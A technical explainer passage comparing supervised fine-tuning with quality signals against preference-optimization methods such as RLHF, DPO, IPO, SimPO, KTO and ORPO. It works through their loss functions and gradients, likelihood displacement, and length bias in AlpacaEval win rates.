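# Supervised fine-tuning with quality signals compared with preference optimization

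## What are the two approaches being compared?

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization are two ways of training a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly web pages. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

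Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example answers and makes it more likely to produce them. Preference optimization trains the model on comparisons in which one answer to a prompt is marked as better than another. Developers usually use SFT first and then preference optimization. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain from the second stage comes from training on comparisons itself, and how much developers could get by putting the same information about quality into supervised training. That alternative, called signal-enriched SFT, adds bad answers, quality labels or written feedback to the good examples.

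### Answers as probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for a model with adjustable weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

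A language model defines a probability distribution over every possible answer to a prompt, and a chat reply is one sample from that distribution. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it gets very small for long answers. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of roughly $10^{-30}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that answer is about −69, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

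The SFT loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of a target answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but according to Lambert, SFT examples have a question-and-answer format, trainers leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that only the answer counts, and they use a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower.

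This loss doesn't measure how good the target answer is, or which other answers would have been worse. Other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at one. As a result, even in the plainest kind of SFT, a model can become worse at predicting good examples while people rate its answers more highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, reports that its SFT models began to overfit after a single pass through the data, judged by loss on held-out demonstrations. Further passes, 16 in all, still improved people's ratings of the answers.

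### Three ways to put quality into supervised data

Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon look bigger near the horizon?" Answer A is "It is an illusion. Photographs show the Moon at the same size whether it is low or high." Answer B is "The thick air near the horizon works like a magnifying glass," which is a common mistake. Plain supervised fine-tuning trains on A and discards B.

A developer can instead keep B as something to avoid. The loss then has a likelihood term, which raises the probability of A, and an unlikelihood term, which lowers the probability of B:

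$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(A \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(B \mid x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training discourages B. A common variant adds $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss for each token of B, where $p$ is the token's probability, so this term has little effect once the token is improbable.

Quality labels let a developer train on both good and bad answers without an unlikelihood term. The developer puts "Quality: good" in front of A and "Quality: bad" in front of B, then runs ordinary SFT on both. The model learns a separate distribution for each label. Training still raises the probability of B, but only after the "bad" label, and the developer always supplies the "good" label when using the model. The idea is older than chat assistants. Ouyang and colleagues list safety-specific control tokens, short markers that steer what a model generates, among the earlier methods for changing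 a model's behaviour. Labels can also be grades, such as one to five, and they do not require two answers to the same prompt.

Written feedback contains more information than a label. A reviewer of B might write, "Air does not magnify the Moon. Call it an illusion and say how one can check." The developer can train on the prompt, B, the comment and the corrected answer together, or use the comment only to obtain a better target. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) takes the second approach. A language model receives the prompt, the first answer and the comment, and writes several refinements. A scoring function picks the refinement that best incorporates the comment, and the model is then fine-tuned on the prompt and that refinement with the ordinary SFT loss, without B. The benefit depends on the refining model's ability to use a comment, which small models lacked. On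 a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters and 1.0% of the time with about 350 million.

### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

The Moon prompt, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, is a preference pair, the basic unit of data for preference optimization. The judgement can come from a person, another language model, or votes on a web forum. A pair records only which answer was judged better, so the chosen answer may itself be poor, and the quality gap between the two may be large or very small. Pairs are still popular because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

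Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first condenses such comparisons into a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer returns a single score $r(x,y)$ instead of token probabilities. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

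Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people choose the first is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference matters. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the chosen answer's predicted probability over all pairs.

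The resulting scores are imprecise estimates of human judgements that are themselves inconsistent. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models had 69.6% accuracy in predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on.

InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF in three steps:

1. Labelers write good answers, and SFT on these demonstrations, about 13,000 prompts in this case, gives a first usable model.
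2. Models from the project, mostly the supervised ones, generate several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and the trainers fit the reward model to the comparisons that follow from the rankings.
3. The model answers 31,000 prompts that come without any human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well while keeping each update small.

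Left to itself, the third step would push the model towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore maximizes the reward minus a penalty for change:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one from the first step. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the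 model being trained may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a reward model and without generating any text during training. They start from a known mathematical fact: for any given reward, one can write down the model that best satisfies the penalized objective. Read backwards, that formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The extra quantity cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The model's probabilities can therefore take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for one pair becomes

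$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The symbols $x$, $y_c$, $y_r$, $\sigma$, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keep their meanings from RLHF, and $\beta$ again governs how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. The margin $m$ is how much more the model has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one, in log-probability relative to the reference model. Invented numbers for one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, show how the loss responds:

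| State of the model | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −19 | −21 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Both down, rejected much further | −22 | −30 | 10 | 0.31 |

At the start the margin is zero by definition, even though the model gives the bad answer a higher probability. The last row has the lowest DPO loss of the three, although the chosen answer is less probable than before training. An SFT loss on the chosen answer would have risen from 20 to 22. Researchers call this pattern likelihood displacement, and it does not occur in plain SFT on the same answer.

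DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, can include SFT. If the model that produced the preference data is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. A table that compares "SFT" with "DPO" may therefore compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO.

### Who wrote the answers

Data are on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, which reinforcement learning calls the "policy", and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as a person or a stronger model. Lambert explains that reinforcement-learning researchers use "on-policy" only for answers from the exact current state of the model, while people who work on preference training also use it for answers from the checkpoint they started from.

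PPO is on-policy in the strict sense because it samples new answers throughout training. DPO on pairs generated by the SFT model is on-policy only in the looser sense, because the dataset stays fixed while the model changes. A public preference dataset with answers from many different models is off-policy for nearly every model trained on it.

SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy too, but SFT can also be on-policy. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples many answers per prompt from the model, keeps those that a reward model rates best or that pass a correctness check, and runs ordinary SFT on them. The source of the answers and the loss are separate choices, so they can be tested separately.

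### Win rates and the length problem

When questions have checkable answers, evaluators can count how many the model gets right. For open-ended requests, they mostly use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. Ouyang and colleagues used human labelers as judges and their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline, because its performance fell near the middle of the models they tested.

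AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that uses a model instead of people to judge answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tested model and a GPT-4 Turbo baseline each answer 805 instructions, and another GPT-4 Turbo model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%. A win rate means little without its baseline, since 60% against a weak model may be a worse performance than 20% against a strong one.

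GPT-4 as a judge also favours long answers. Dubois and colleagues compared the baseline model with itself, changing only the instruction about length. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%. Preference training tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, so some of the win rate that a DPO model gains over an SFT model may come from length alone.

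Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms: which model answered, how much longer its answer was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With the correction, the gap between the baseline model's concise and detailed answers shrank, with win rates ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though over only 38 models and with a p-value of 0.07. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones that had gone through RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers.

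The correction can also fail when training has made nearly all of a model's answers long, because the regression then has little data for separating length from quality. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the correction needs some long and some short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval does not check for them. Average answer length is therefore useful context for either version of the score.

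### What can differ between two trained models

Two models that carry the labels "SFT" and "DPO" may differ in any of five respects.

- The data, meaning the prompts, their number and the kind of quality signal. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, kept the loss (DPO) and the starting model fixed and exchanged only the preference dataset. The average score over their benchmark categories ran from 51.5 to 61.0, where the starting model had 56.8.
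- Who generated the answers: the model in training, another model or people.
- The loss and its settings. Lambert recalls that DPO produced few notable models until developers found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates, so a badly tuned run can pass for a weak method.
- The starting model, which may be fresh from pretraining or may already have gone through SFT, sometimes on the very answers that appear as chosen in the pairs.
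- The computation. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO two, by the count of Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, and RLHF also has to generate text throughout training.

Many published comparisons change several of these at once. InstructGPT's SFT baseline was trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Its RLHF model also used human rankings for another 33,000 prompts and extensive reinforcement learning on its own answers. When labelers prefer the RLHF model, the result is evidence for the whole recipe, not for any single ingredient. Ivison and colleagues complain that data, algorithms and evaluations vary so widely between studies that it is hard to tell which of them matters. Their own comparison of DPO with PPO uses the same preference data and base model for both, but PPO generates new answers and DPO does not, so the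 loss and the source of the answers still change together.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the loss would train SFT and DPO from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, with SFT using only the chosen answers. DPO would still process two answers per prompt where plain SFT processes one, so the two methods could not be matched on both data and computation.

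## How does a preference loss differ mathematically from a likelihood loss?

SFT and DPO both update a model using gradients of answers' log-probabilities. They differ in which answers they use, whether they raise or lower each answer's probability, and how much weight each answer gets during training. DPO's gradient splits exactly into an SFT step on the chosen answer and an unlikelihood step on the rejected one. Both steps have the same weight, which shrinks as the margin between the two answers grows.

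### The gradient of DPO, step by step

The gradient of a loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, measures how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters $\theta$ increases slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The SFT loss on the chosen answer $y_c$ to a prompt $x$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, so its gradient is $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, and each step raises the log-probability of $y_c$. The coefficient on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ always has magnitude 1, however probable the answer has become.

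The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, a function of a function, so the chain rule applies.

1. The logistic function has the derivative $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and $1-\sigma(z)$ equals $\sigma(-z)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is therefore $-\sigma(-z)$.
2. Here $z = \beta m$, which contributes a factor of $\beta$ and the gradient of the margin.
3. The margin contains four log-probabilities. Two belong to the frozen reference model, so their gradients are zero. The other two have the gradients $g_c = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ for the chosen answer and $g_r = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ for the rejected one, so $\nabla_\theta m = g_c - g_r$.

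Multiplying the pieces gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Let $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The DPO gradient equals that of the loss $-w \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + w \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ with $w$ held constant. The first term is the SFT loss weighted by $w$, and the second is an unlikelihood term. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write DPO in this form in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. The gradients match only at the parameters where $w$ was computed, so a trainer using the split version would have to recompute $w$ after every step.

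The weight starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair because every margin starts at zero. It falls towards zero as the margin grows and rises towards $\beta$ if the margin turns negative. With $\beta = 0.1$, margins of 0, 4 and 10 give weights of 0.050, 0.040 and 0.027. With $\beta = 1$, the same margins give 0.5, 0.018 and 0.00005. So $\beta$ sets both the scale of the weight and how quickly it falls as the margin grows. The rate of decline probably matters more in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its size and so removes much of the overall scale.

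The weight concentrates training on pairs that the model orders badly compared with the reference model, which helps when the labels are right. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mislabelled pair is also likely to get a large weight, because a reasonable model tends to rank the two responses in the opposite order to the wrong label. The formula cannot distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one.

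### A model with only three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A, the chosen one, with probability 0.20; B, the rejected one, with 0.30; and C, which appears in no training pair, with 0.50. Each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Increasing the logit of an answer with probability $p$ raises that answer's log-probability at the rate $1-p$ and lowers every other answer's log-probability at the rate $p$.

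The SFT gradient for A is therefore 0.8 on A's logit, −0.3 on B's and −0.5 on C's. With a step weight of 0.5, the logits move by +0.40, −0.15 and −0.25. Lowering B's log-probability with the same step weight moves them by +0.10, −0.35 and +0.25. Adding the two gives the first DPO step with $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, which moves the logits by +0.5, −0.5 and 0.

| Update | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) |
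|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Likelihood term only (SFT) | 0.315 | 0.273 | 0.412 |
| Unlikelihood term only | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| Both terms (DPO) | 0.326 | 0.180 | 0.494 |

SFT barely lowers the probability of B, the bad answer. Most of the probability that A gains comes from C, which started with the most. The unlikelihood term removes 0.103 from B, but 0.098 of that goes to C and less than 0.006 to A. If C is worse than B, this step makes the model worse. With both terms, the two effects on C's logit cancel, and C's probability changes only slightly, because the total it is divided by changes.

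After the first DPO step, the margin is exactly 1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. A second step brings the probabilities to 0.403, 0.130 and 0.467, and the weight drops to 0.18. After ten steps the margin is about 3.0. If both terms had kept their initial weight of 0.5, the margin would be 10.

That difference is the main protection DPO has that a plain sum of likelihood and unlikelihood lacks. Rafailov and colleagues tried the plain sum, with a coefficient between 0.05 and 1 on the unlikelihood term, as a baseline on a task of writing positive film reviews. They left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless text. Its sample summaries of forum posts contain a few sensible words followed by long runs of "when", which they attribute to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. A log-probability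 has no lower limit, so a loss that rewards lowering it at a constant rate keeps pushing it down, however low it already is.

DPO's weight never quite reaches zero either. On a fixed pair with a fixed label, the margin keeps growing, only more and more slowly.

### How other losses set the weights

The same derivation works for any loss that depends on the model only through the margin. If the loss is $f(m)$, its gradient is $f'(m)$ times the same difference of two log-probability gradients. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO and two of its relatives as cases of this general form, called generalized preference optimization. Every loss in the family puts equal and opposite weights on the two answers, but the losses differ in how the weight changes with the margin.

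Other losses break the symmetry by normalizing for length, adding an SFT term or scoring each answer on its own. For each loss, the table gives the weight with which a training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and the weight with which it lowers the rejected answer's. The last column applies the formulas to A and B at the start of the three-answer example, treating each answer as a single token and setting all adjustable constants to 1.

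| Loss | Weight raising the chosen answer | Weight lowering the rejected answer | A and B at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answer | $1$ | $0$ | 1 and 0 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | $1$ | $\alpha\,p/(1-p)$ for each negative token | 1 and 0.43 |
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | the same | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| IPO | $1/\tau - 2m$ | the same | 1 and 1 |
| SimPO | $(\beta/\ell_c)\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | $(\beta/\ell_r)\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | 0.80 and 0.80 |
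| KTO | $\beta\,v_c(1-v_c)$ | $\beta\,v_r(1-v_r)$ | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| ORPO | $1 + \lambda\delta/(1-p_c)$ | $\lambda\delta/(1-p_r)$ | 1.79 and 0.90 |
| Policy gradient | $R(y_c)$, when the model samples it | $-R(y_r)$, when the model samples it | 1 and 0 |

**Token-level unlikelihood.** Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the variant that adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. They used it to reduce repetition, mostly penalizing words that had already appeared in the text. The weight $\alpha p/(1-p)$ is large when the model strongly expects the token and approaches zero as the token becomes improbable. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 9 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. This decline depends only on the bad token's probability, whereas in DPO it depends on the margin, which also includes the good answer and the reference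 model.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic function with a square, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. The weight is zero when the margin equals the target $1/(2\tau)$ and negative beyond it, so if the model overshoots, training lowers the probability of the chosen answer and raises that of the rejected one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO's stronger regularization toward the reference model to this square, since minimizing the DPO loss need not keep the model near the reference.

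The drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that training therefore pushes hard on pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality and stops early on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect fit leaves the order wrong when the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target. In the example, the reference log-ratio of A to B is $\log(0.2/0.3)$, about −0.41. With $\tau = 2$ the target is 0.25, so at zero loss the model still prefers B.

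**Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** drops the reference model. Its score $s$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token, where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the answers' lengths. The loss pushes $s$ to be at least $\gamma$. Because there is no reference, the model's initial preference for B affects the loss from the start, so the weight in the example starts at 0.80, compared with 0.5 for DPO. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), dropping the reference keeps the training score in line with the probabilities that the model uses to generate text, which DPO often fails to do.

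Dividing by length also changes how much each token counts. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each rejected token gets twice the weight of each chosen token, whereas DPO weights them all equally. *SimPO* (2024) also tested length normalization and a target margin $\gamma$ in DPO. An addition to the paper reports that neither helped consistently, and that length normalization helped significantly only with the Mistral base model, where the preference data had a strong length bias. The paper's explanation is that DPO already has a target for each pair, because the reference model's log-ratio plays the role of $\gamma$.

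Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) scores each answer separately, so it needs only labels of good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this as KTO's main saving in data. In the table, $v$ is the logistic function applied to the difference between $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the answer and a baseline averaged over the model's answers. The product $v(1-v)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $v = 0.5$ and shrinks toward 0 as $v$ approaches 0 or 1. KTO therefore gives little weight to an answer that the model treats very differently from its label, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks very differently from their labels. This should make KTO more tolerant of wrong labels but slower to learn from answers that are truly hard.

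**Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** adds a comparison to the SFT loss (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*). It compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, and $\delta$ is the rejected answer's share of the sum of the two odds. The weight on the chosen answer never drops below 1, so SFT still raises that answer's likelihood once the model strongly favors it and the comparison has little effect. This keeps the model near the data without a reference model. The factors $1/(1-p_c)$ and $1/(1-p_r)$ would be almost exactly 1 for whole answers, whose probabilities are tiny, but they matter in ORPO because it normalizes likelihoods for length. SimPO adopted this normalization from ORPO, according to *RainbowPO* (2024).

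**Policy gradient** methods are a family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. The model samples an answer, and the training step multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by $R(y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The last column assumes rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. With those rewards and no penalty, policy gradient has the same weights as SFT on correct answers, which matters for the question of who writes the answers.

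### Does DPO's gradient lean towards the rejected answer?

Several papers argue that DPO is better at teaching a model what to avoid than what to produce, and they trace this to an imbalance in the gradient. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give the clearest version. They define $x_1$ as the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ as the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss becomes $-\log\big(x_1^\beta/(x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta)\big)$. With $w$ again standing for the weight in the DPO gradient, its derivatives with respect to the two ratios simplify to

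$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{w}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = \frac{w}{x_2}$$

Dividing the first by the second and ignoring the sign gives $x_2/x_1$. Training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, so this ratio falls below one, and Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability faster than it raises the chosen answer's. Their paper contains no experiments. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) repeats the calculation to argue for adding negative examples to SFT.

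The ratio $x_2/x_1$ is algebraically correct and equals $e^{-m}$, so it is 1 at the start of training and drops below 1 when the margin is positive. But it measures how the loss responds to a change in probability, whereas a training step changes parameters. A parameter change alters each probability by an amount proportional to that probability: $\nabla_\theta x_1 = x_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, and likewise for $x_2$. Multiplying the loss's derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ by these factors cancels the $1/x_1$ in the first and the $1/x_2$ in the second, leaving $w$ in both. The imbalance therefore appears only when the loss is differentiated with respect to probability rather than log-probability.

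In the example, $x_2/x_1$ poorly predicts how much each probability changes. After the first DPO step it is 0.37, so the loss is 2.7 times as sensitive to B's ratio as to A's. But in the second step, A's probability rises by 0.077 and B's falls by 0.050.

Later papers make the same point with reciprocals. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write the gradient of each answer as $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$ and argue that it becomes extremely large as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. Houliston and colleagues use the same expression and reasoning. However, the fraction is the gradient of the log-probability, so its numerator shrinks along with its denominator. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, warn of unbounded updates because of the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, although they also write the gradient with equal weights on the two log-probabilities.

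The gradient stays bounded at the level of logits, because the derivative of B's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which cannot exceed 1. *3D-Properties* (2024) carries the same worrying derivatives through to the logits of single tokens and finds that DPO may not cause numerical instability there.

Equal weights still do not guarantee equal effects, and three asymmetries survive.

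- The loss has no preference about how the margin grows. Cho and colleagues plot it for a chosen answer with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. The chosen answer can add at most 0.92 to the margin, even if its probability reaches one. Pushing the rejected answer down to 0.001 adds 4.6, and there is no limit below that. The loss can therefore approach its minimum with the chosen answer at any probability above zero.
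- The gradients that the equal weights multiply can differ in size. A chosen token with probability 0.99 has a derivative of 0.01 on its own logit. A rejected token with probability 0.01 has one of 0.99. Late in training, the rejected answer may therefore dominate the combined update, though by a bounded amount for each token.
- In the three-answer model, a small DPO step changes A's log-probability at a rate proportional to $1 - p_A + p_B$ and B's at $-(1 + p_A - p_B)$. The chosen answer moves faster while it is the less probable of the two, and the rejected answer moves faster afterwards. In the second step of the example, B loses 0.33 in log-probability and A gains 0.21.

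So the claim is wrong about the weights and partly right about the outcome, a difference that matters to anyone trying to repair the loss. Many developers add an SFT term to DPO, which raises the weight on the chosen answer from $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$. Cho and colleagues observe that with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term outweighs DPO's own by at least ten to one, so the chosen side of the update is almost entirely SFT. Xiao, Ge and colleagues instead use the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$. Its weights on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are 1 and $x_2$, the ratio in the second term, so the push on the rejected answer fades as that answer becomes less likely. This changes the balance between the two weights, whether or not their diagnosis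 is right.

### What the weights leave out

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes training methods as combinations of three interchangeable parts: the source of the data, the coefficient on each token's log-probability gradient, and a device that keeps training stable, such as the KL penalty. SFT has a coefficient of 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a coefficient of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, whether the answers come from the starting model or the latest version. The source of the data matters even when the coefficients are the same, because as the model moves away from its starting point, fresh samples include answers that the starting model would rarely have produced.

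The source also determines what a negative weight does. Suppose the three-answer model learns by policy gradient from its own samples, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and C and no KL penalty. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, which here is 0.2. The weights become 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B and C. The average update stays the same, because the effect of the baseline cancels out when the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. The negative weights only reduce the noise from drawing a few samples.

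In DPO, the rejected term changes the direction of the update, and it applies even if the model would never write the rejected answer. A rejected answer taken from another model, with a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the model being trained, has the same starting weight of $\beta/2$ as a mistake the model makes in a third of its replies. Policy gradient would practically never sample the unlikely answer.

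The weights also say nothing about parameters that answers share. In the three-answer model each answer has its own logit, but a real network computes all its answers with the same parameters. As before, $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx \eta\, w\,\big(\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

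The first term is the chosen answer's gain from its own SFT step, and the second is its loss or gain from the unlikelihood step on the rejected answer. When each answer has its own logit, the bracket equals $1 - p_A + p_B$, which is always positive, so the chosen answer cannot lose probability. In a network, the two gradients can overlap so much that $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$. The chosen answer then loses probability, which is called likelihood displacement.

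When two answers begin with the same words, their tokens and contexts are identical up to the first difference, so the gradients for those tokens are identical. DPO weights these gradients equally and subtracts one from the other, so they cancel exactly. SFT would train on the same tokens at full strength. In SimPO, the cancellation is incomplete whenever the answers differ in length.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), generalizes the point to any pair of examples. It splits the influence of a training example on another into a prediction gap, which supplies the force of the update, and similarity and normalization, which determine how much of that force reaches the other example. Changing the loss alters the force, while the similarity depends on the network and the data.

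The gradient at one moment also does not show what its two halves contribute over a whole run. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this for DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They collected the fully trained model's answers, went back to earlier checkpoints, and calculated whether the chosen-answer term or the rejected-answer term was moving the model towards those answers. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the movement came from the chosen-answer term. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the chosen-answer term at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected-answer term moved it away, and later in training the two switched roles. A similar switch appeared in Qwen3-1.7B. The measure does not assess whether the final answers were good.

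## What does lowering the probability of a rejected answer do to the model?

Lowering the probability of a rejected answer raises the probability of other answers, because the probabilities must add up to one. Losses such as DPO have no term that controls which answers gain. In experiments, the answers that gained probability were ones the model already favoured, near-copies of the chosen answer and, in the worst cases, answers with the opposite meaning. The chosen answer can also lose probability.

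### Where the removed probability goes

When every answer has its own logit, an unlikelihood step raises the logit of each answer except the rejected one in proportion to that answer's current probability. The logit of an answer with probability 0.60 rises four times as much as that of an answer with probability 0.15, so the distribution becomes more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

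The effect grows when the rejected answer is already improbable, as Ren emphasizes. Suppose the model gives the rejected answer a probability of only 0.001, and a trainer applies one unlikelihood step with a step weight of 0.5:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| Chosen | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| Another answer | 0.149 | 0.128 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

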